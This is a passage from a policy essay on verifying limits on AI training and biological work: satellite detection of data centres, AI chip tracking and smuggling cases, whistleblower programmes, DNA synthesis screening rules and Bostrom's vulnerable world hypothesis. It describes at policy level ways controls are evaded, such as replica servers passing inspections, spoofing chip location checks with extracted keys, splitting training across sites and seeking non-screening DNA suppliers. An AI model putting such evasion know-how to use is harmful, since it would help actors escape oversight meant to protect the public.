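The claim that satellites can find sites above 10 megawatts rests on one study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In 2025 Joshua Clymer built a program to classify satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. This shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts, but four misses don't show how small a site a determined intelligence agency could find.

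Deliberate concealment would make detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, and they describe the uncertainty as large. They also leave out legal and commercial obstacles, national sovereignty, and how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. These could matter more than the technical obstacles. For example, Iran's government shut inspectors out of its enrichment plants even though their locations were known.

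### Counting the chips

Investigators can also start by tracing who owns the chips. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China in general. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could reduce the number of unexplained chips to about a million. That would limit the size of the largest possible hidden cluster, but only very loosely, since a million chips could fill ten sites of 100,000. Epoch AI matched only 15 percent of the world's chips to particular large facilities. For most of the rest, outsiders may know who bought a chip without knowing where it is.

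### Chip smuggling

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and investigators have had considerable practice looking for missing chips because of smuggling. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips into China.

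Five days later the US Justice Department announced charges against three people accused of diverting servers (the computers that hold the chips) to China for customers including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*. Some of the customers allegedly had ties to the Chinese military. AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that the group allegedly used replica servers to pass US inspections after the real ones had left. No court has tested these allegations, and the charges do not accuse Nvidia of taking part.

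If the allegations are true, they weaken the case for relying on ownership records. A register could list the correct first buyer but the wrong country for the chips, and an inspector who only counted machines could wrongly confirm the record. Huang told the senators that chips probably leaked from Nvidia's "customer's customer's customer", where the company had little control.

In a separate case in August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a senior manager at Nvidia, in connection with a shipment of 130 B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), a summary of a Financial Times article. A server of this type normally holds eight chips, so the shipment would have contained about 1,040, each more powerful than an H100. That is enough for ten of the container-sized projects in the table. Even if the buyer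 put all the chips in one building, satellites would probably miss it.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved, according to *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Koopmanschap and Barten are probably right that governments could track new chips in principle. But a small project needs so few chips that even minor leaks in a tracking system could supply it.

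### Rules on where chips are

CSET considers a "ping" system, backed by physical inspections, the most practical way to check a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area.

The chip proves its identity with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could make it appear that the chip was somewhere else. CSET expects a ping system to produce useful leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that policymakers have given too little attention to its weaknesses. It recommends that a certified outside organisation run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

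Chip companies have given conflicting accounts of whether chips can be tracked. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored a tracking bill, says that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm it.

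Nvidia has since taken a step towards tracking its chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location-checking tool. The US Commerce Department can then audit the results.

Congress may go further and require businesses to track their chips. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes this requirement (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licences for remote access to AI chips. The House had not yet voted on the bill.

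The clause on remote access covers remote use of chips, which location checks cannot detect. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass every ping test because they are where their owners say they are. Only the cloud company can learn who is using them and roughly for what.

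### Whistleblowers and interviews

Engineers who work on a secret training run know things that satellite images and shipping records don't show, so the plan in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives people an important role. Three of its six largely independent layers are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work, and satellite images only supplement the six layers.

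Baker and colleagues' plan covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months. They think each of its six layers, fully developed, could verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to defeat them all. Most of the technical devices still need research, and until that research is done, a violator could probably get around them. Governments could set up whistleblower programmes and interviews much sooner.

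Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, and expect them to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie.

The Soviet and Iraqi biological programmes support the more cautious view, since both governments kept almost all of their staff quiet for years.

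Grimes's formula for the chance that a secret leaks can be used to estimate roughly how much a whistleblower programme would have to increase the leak rate. If 500 people worked on a secret AI project for two years, the chance of exposure would be only about 21 percent, even at the highest of Grimes's three leak rates. To raise that chance to 50 percent, a programme would have to increase the rate about three and a half times, to 0.085 percent per person per year. Rewards and legal protection might achieve this increase in a country where engineers can travel and change jobs. For a team of 20 over the same period, the rate would have to be about 2.1 percent, or 86 times Grimes's highest figure.

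An agreement would also remove some of the excuses that kept people quiet about He Jiankui's gene-edited babies. An engineer who knew the limit on training and had a confidential number to call would find it easier to decide whether to report a violation.

Interviews should work best alongside chip records, just as UN inspectors in Iraq got further once they could question officials about specific imports. An inspector who knows that a company bought 20,000 chips can ask several employees separately what the chips are used for, and compare their answers with the company's power bill.

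### What a state can hide, and what a small actor can train

A state can hide a data centre in ways that a private group can't. It can ban foreign aircraft from flying over the site, order the electricity company to keep quiet, and build inside a military base that already draws a lot of power. It can also stop its engineers from leaving the country. But a state that wants to build models that compete with the best needs a very large number of chips. The 100,000-chip site in the table uses a thousand times as much power as the container, and its owner has to buy, install and cool a thousand times as many chips.

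A small actor with 100 chips is almost invisible to satellites and electricity companies. Whether it could train a forbidden model depends on where governments set the threshold, and the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed differ by a factor of a thousand. Two would ban training above 10^27 operations, which 100 chips would need nearly 800 years to reach. The strictest would ban training above 10^24, which they would reach in about nine and a half months, and would require monitoring above 10^22, which they would reach in three days.

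The limit is also weaker for someone who starts with a finished model. The strictest proposal sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 operations for further training, which the container could reach in 29 days. A small group can therefore avoid most of the computation that would otherwise restrict it by adapting an open model.

### How long the limits last

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten do not estimate how fast the requirement will fall, so the table below uses three assumed rates. It shows how long a project that now needs 10,000 H100-equivalents would take to shrink to the size of a hospital's cooling plant or a container.

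| Computing needed each year | Years until 1,000 are enough | Years until 100 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Falls by half | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| Falls to a third | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Falls to a tenth | 1.0 | 2.0 |

Even at the slowest rate, a project that satellites can now detect would fit in a container within seven years, and better chips would shorten that time. If a new chip did twice as much work for the same power, a 10-megawatt site would hold 20,000 H100-equivalents, and a site with 10,000 would fall below the size at which Clymer's program was reliable.

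A small team that matched today's best models four years from now would still be far behind the leaders at that time. But its model could still be dangerous if today's models are already dangerous without safeguards, as Anthropic suspects its own are. The team would also need to know the new methods, so reaching today's level could take longer if leading developers kept those methods secret.

A state could hide a large project more easily by dividing it among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of about 5,000 chips might work together on a large training run. Twenty such groups would have 100,000 chips, but each site would draw only about 5 megawatts. This is one reason they would track chips rather than search for secret data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten add that training methods that need less communication between chips could eventually let people use ordinary consumer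 hardware, which their analysis leaves out.

Dividing the project also gives outsiders more places to discover it. If each site has a 5 percent chance of discovery in a year, independent of the others, the chance that someone finds at least one of 20 is 64 percent. Each site needs its own building, power connection and technicians, and the data passing between sites may be noticeable.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter or leave each group of chips, which would make it harder to divide training among groups. A group of 128 chips, for example, could keep fast connections inside it but have only a slow link to the outside. The link could carry enough data to answer users' questions but too little to share the results of training. Inspectors could probably add such limits with small changes to existing technology, but only to chips they can reach, so the limits would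 not affect a project built from smuggled chips.

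## Which controls still work when the actor is small?

Small actors are hard to search for because almost everyone who resembles one is innocent. Suppose a test catches 99 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. If a supplier ran it on a million customers, ten of whom were planning something dangerous, the supplier would get about 10,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in a thousand would be right. Investigators looking for ten secret data centres among a million buildings would have the same problem. But if an intelligence agency used an equally good test on twenty suspected states, five of which had a secret programme, the agency would probably flag all five and rarely flag an innocent one, so about 97 percent of its flags would be right.

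The difference comes entirely from the base rate. If *b* is that rate, *s* the share of real cases the test catches and *f* the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are right = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The base rate *b* is 0.001 percent among the customers and 25 percent among the states. No real test of a state's intentions is this accurate, as the misjudgement of Iraq in 2003 showed, but even a poor test is useful when the base rate is high. If a test catches 80 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 20 percent of the others, about 57 percent of the states it flags will be real cases, compared with about one in 25,000 of the customers it flags.

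Human follow-up can make a mass screening system useful if it draws on new information, but looking at the same order again would add little. A second check, as accurate as the first but independent of it, would cut the 10,000 innocent customers flagged to about 100, and roughly one in 11 of the remaining flags would be correct. A third such check would leave about one innocent customer alongside the ten real cases. In the Cologne ricin case, the order for castor beans was stronger evidence because police already had reports about the buyer's beliefs.

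At an hour each, following up on the first 10,000 flags would take one person more than five years. The response to a customer's first flag must also be mild, such as a question or a delayed parcel, since nearly all of these customers have done nothing wrong.

### Export lists and suspicious purchases

Governments list equipment, chemicals and organisms that companies may not send abroad without a licence. Many supplier countries coordinate their lists through the Australia Group, which was formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons. A licence application gives officials the buyer's name, address and stated purpose before the goods leave. Export controls work best against states that need foreign machinery. They don't catch a small actor who buys everything at home, because domestic sales need no export licence.

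Lists also cover only what the people who wrote them thought of. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) notes that American export rules for biology have historically named specific organisms and sequences, and that AI tools could soon make such lists obsolete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) still counts export controls among the main legal safeguards against making harmful agents from scratch, but finds that enforcement is not keeping up with the technology.

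Some governments rely on shops to flag suspicious domestic purchases. Since February 2021, European Union law has required businesses, including online marketplaces, to report suspicious purchases of listed bomb-making ingredients within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain what a product is for or who insists on paying a large sum in cash. Most buyers of these chemicals want them for a farm, a pool or a workshop, and a shop assistant who notices such signs helps with this base-rate problem by adding information that the order doesn't contain. But the law concerns explosives, so it would not have required anyone to report the castor beans ordered in Cologne.

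### Screening DNA orders

Companies make DNA to order from sequences that customers send. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. If the sequence matches, a specialist asks whether the customer has a good reason to want it. A vaccine laboratory can usually resolve a false alarm with a few emails, though this takes some time.

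*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces US screening to a series of reactions that began after scientists chemically synthesised poliovirus in 2002. Private groups wrote the first screening software, and the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. Tests have since shown that some suppliers fill orders they should have questioned.

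Under a 2024 federal framework, scientists with government grants were to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened orders, but the framework relied largely on suppliers to vouch for their own screening. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the main duties. Suppliers to federally funded life scientists must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the chemical letters of DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers' identities, report flagged orders to the authorities, and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines, which print DNA in the buyer's laboratory, must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised,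 with limited exceptions for offline use.

The penalties fall on both the buyer and the buyer's institution. A university can lose its federal funding over one scientist's violation and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years. Administrators and colleagues therefore have a strong reason to watch what a laboratory orders, so the policy adds to community oversight as well as state inspection.

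Scientists quoted in *Science* mostly welcomed the policy but found gaps, according to a Chinese summary of the article (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but noted that NIST has much to do quickly and no certain funding. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but leave some ways around it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy does not bind owners of the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering synthetic DNA.

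The largest gap is private funding. About a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Many private buyers will still face screening because their supplier also serves universities. But a supplier with only private customers can legally skip screening, which saves money.

Congress could close this gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the commerce secretary to write binding screening rules. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the act would cover every supplier selling to American customers and would require audits and adversarial tests. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft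 AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Manufacturers that already screen have a commercial reason to support a mandate, because they compete with those that don't. Mehta and Hopkins warn that badly written rules could also protect large companies from competition, because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

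| Place | Rule on DNA screening | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federal grantees | Must buy from certified suppliers | Adopted; full effect in October 2027 |
| United States, everyone else | Senate bill S. 3741 and House bill H.R. 10197 | Pending; both lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027 |
| European Union | Would bind all companies that make or sell synthetic DNA, with fines of up to 5 percent of global revenue | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
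| United Kingdom | Guidance for suppliers and users | Voluntary |
| New Zealand | Would make screening mandatory | Bill stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| China | No national rule, though large suppliers such as BGI follow an industry standard | Voluntary |

American rules can influence suppliers elsewhere because buyers in the United States account for 30 to 40 percent of the world market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that a rule for that market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. However, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) found in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have publicly identifiable screening. They can both be right, since a few large companies fill many of the orders. But someone with a harmful aim can look for a supplier that doesn't screen,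 so the share of orders screened probably overstates the protection.

The funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030 are for more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and for 90 percent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). If the second figure applies to the suppliers that screen, about 72 percent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. A person who approached three suppliers at random would then have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one that missed it, and a 98 percent chance of being noticed by at least one. Refusing an order therefore protects much more if the supplier also reports it to an authority that hears from every supplier, which makes the reporting duty one of the most valuable parts of the new American policy.

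Screening does little about qualified insiders. Evans and Noyce, who recreated horsepox for a vaccine company, would have passed any reasonable customer check, and Bruce Ivins already had anthrax in his laboratory.

### Registering laboratories

DNA screening would not have stopped the Reedley laboratory either. Howell reports that Jia Bei Zhu and his associates bought pathogens from accredited American suppliers. Because federal law requires registration only for listed agents such as anthrax, nobody in government has a full list of private laboratories working with infectious organisms.

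Members of Congress responded to Reedley with two bills, neither of which had become law when Howell urged their passage in March 2026. The Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories and create a federal team to respond when officials find a suspicious one. The STOP Health Threats Act would give local officials equipment and training to recognise unsafe laboratories. The second bill fits the case better, because a city code officer found the warehouse and its owner was unlikely to have volunteered it for evaluation. But the response team could have helped after she found it, because the town struggled to get anyone to test the vials.

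Like a treaty declaration, a register would miss people with something to hide, but it would let prosecutors charge the owner of an unregistered laboratory without proving a plan to harm anyone. Zhu's jury convicted him only of offences connected with faulty tests. Suppliers could also refuse to ship pathogens to unregistered addresses. Howell proposes a similar system, with identity checks and reporting for people who acquire dangerous pathogens beyond those on the present list. The Department of Health and Human Services could run the system, or Congress could create a separate agency modelled on the nuclear regulator.

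The White House adopted a wider policy on high-risk biology in July 2026. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that the whole biomedical research enterprise must assess and monitor risks (Nextgov, *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). That principle is broad, but inspectors would need a statute to give them the right to enter a private warehouse.

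Some specialists also want an international register. *The Urgent Need for an Overhaul of Global Biorisk Management* proposes an institution that would track maximum-containment laboratories and oversee extremely high-risk research. These laboratories are few, expensive and mostly public, so we would learn more from the register about states than about small actors.

### Protecting people who report

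Employees often know more than any supplier or inspector, and the law can make it safer for them to speak. American workplace safety law forbids employers to punish workers who report a hazard, although a worker normally has only 30 days to complain of retaliation. European Union law protects people who report breaches in fields such as public health and nuclear safety, and requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up an internal reporting channel. A laboratory with a dozen staff usually doesn't have to set one up, but its workers can go straight to the authorities.

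In the earlier formula for reporting a colleague, a witness should speak up when the chance of being right exceeds L / (B + L), where B is the value of a correct report and L is the loss from a mistaken one. If both are 5, the witness must be more than 50 percent sure. Legal protection that reduces L to 2 lowers the threshold to 29 percent, and adding a reward that raises B to 10 lowers it to 17 percent.

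Financial rewards may matter more in a small firm than in a large one. A university employee who reports a dangerous experiment can keep the same job, but a correct report about a laboratory like Zhu's closes the business and puts the witness out of work, which a ban on retaliation can't prevent. The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the government, lets private people sue on the government's behalf and normally keep 15 to 30 percent of what they recover. Because the new DNA policy ties compliance to this law, a university employee who knew of false assurances should be able to use it, but someone working for a company that takes no public money could not.

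Howell recommends stronger protection for people who report biosafety violations or worrying research. But even a generous law would do nothing about a project with no employees, and little about one whose members are all committed to it.

### Weighing numbers against power

Governments have to divide their effort between a few powerful states and a very large number of weak individuals. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models this choice for biology. In the model, an actor must complete a chain of independent steps before a release can happen. The chance of completing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so weak actors far outnumber strong ones.

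If an actor has a chance *p* of completing each of *n* steps, the chance of completing them all is *p*ⁿ. Multiplying this by the number of actors, N, and the share who intend to try, *q*, gives the expected number of successes:

expected successes = N × *q* × *p*ⁿ

The table shows a simplified version with invented numbers. It assumes that 10,000 individuals try, each with a 10 percent chance of success at each step, along with 100 groups with a 50 percent chance and two states with a 90 percent chance.

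| Steps needed | Individuals | Groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 6.3 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

With eight steps, a state is the most likely source even though individuals outnumber states 5,000 to one, but individuals dominate when there are only two steps. Sandberg and Nelson reach the same conclusion from their fuller model, in which the expected perpetrator is powerful but weaker actors quickly overtake powerful ones as steps are removed. In the table, a kit or an AI model that removed four of the eight steps would multiply individuals' successes by 10,000 and states' by only about 1.5.

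The best argument for purchase controls is that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an actor most. One extra step as hard as the others would cut individuals' successes by 90 percent, groups' by 50 percent and states' by 10 percent. DNA screening is meant to keep materials hard to get, and screening by AI companies is meant to do the same for expert advice. However, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that American officials still depend on voluntary consultations with those companies. These controls would do little to stop a state, so governments need inspections, intelligence and diplomacy for states however much they spend on screening.

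The model simplifies a good deal. It counts successes rather than deaths, although a state could do far more damage with a single success. A state may also build a weapon without ever using it, while a lone attacker usually intends to use one. Power also depends on more than size, since an insider like Ivins has the resources of a government at some steps.

Montague (2023) argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that one step in developing a new agent with global consequences is so difficult that only a well-resourced actor with a deliberate aim could complete it. He considers access controls on large numbers of people damaging, so he would drop them and use intelligence to find big programmes. He presents this as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says place most of the danger in small actors, but they did so only for short chains of steps. Their point about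 the hardest step supports his reasoning if he is right about that step.

Montague's advice is less convincing on detection. He expects a large programme to leave many detectable traces, yet by the mid-1980s American analysts had identified only a handful of the Soviet Union's 40 to 50 biological weapons facilities. His argument also concerns global catastrophes, but a government has good reason to stop smaller attacks too, such as one that would kill a hundred people.

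Nelson has since warned against neglecting states as well. She and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus. In their article, quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, they call threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

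Purchase controls depend on a dangerous project needing something that a supplier can refuse to sell. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a project needed no such thing. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

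Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had instead found a way to release the same energy with glass, metal and a battery. Scientists could not have kept the secret for long, because others would have rediscovered it, and no government could have eliminated such common materials. Even if almost nobody wanted to destroy a city, a few people would have done so.

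Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

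The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible remedies: restricting technology, narrowing the range of human motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. Bostrom concludes that a general defence against a black ball that any individual could use would require constant surveillance of everyone, everywhere, perhaps even before the technology was invented.

He sets the standard so high because the police would have to stop every attempt. Suppose 100 million people could use such a technology and one in ten million wanted to, giving ten attempts. To have a 99 percent chance of stopping all ten, the police would need a 99.9 percent chance of stopping each one. They don't prevent murder or fraud nearly that reliably.

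Bostrom's case for surveillance and global governance is conditional on the vulnerable world hypothesis. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A comment on the online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* quotes his view that the case is only as strong as the probability that the hypothesis is true. He told the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

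Some critics dispute the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, another online essay, argues that few people want a global catastrophe and that we need not assume technology will keep developing. The first point matters less than it seems, because ten people in 100 million are enough in the example above. But nobody has measured how many people would try to cause a catastrophe, and the whole argument for the hypothesis depends on that number being above zero.

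Constant surveillance would also take privacy from billions of people to stop a handful. Bostrom replies that even people suspicious of surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of a region. They might, but they would have to decide before anyone knew whether it was necessary. Harsher surveillance might also make a few frightened people hostile. Hobby biologists in some countries already avoid talking about their home laboratories.

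The danger of abuse is at least as serious. A government that could watch everyone could also find every journalist, opponent and whistleblower. The KGB watched the staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which helped keep the programme secret. Universal surveillance would therefore make individuals easier to stop but a state's own covert work harder to expose, unless somebody outside the government could watch it too.

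It is also unclear whether such a system would work. A test that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the 100 million people in the example would produce a million false alarms for ten real cases. Better tests and automated follow-up could reduce the false alarms, but a worldwide system would also need the consent of governments that now turn inspectors away from known nuclear sites.

For biology, Bostrom suggests narrower measures that would give partial protection, such as background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories, licences for amateurs, and having a few closely watched suppliers synthesise DNA as a service instead of letting anyone buy the machines. The American rule that a new benchtop machine must get a screener's permission before printing partly achieves the last of these. Tracking AI chips applies a similar idea to computing, and is also weak against the smallest buyers.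 Because these measures watch particular purchases and workplaces rather than whole populations, a larger share of the people they cover are likely to be dangerous, and a government gets much less power to abuse.
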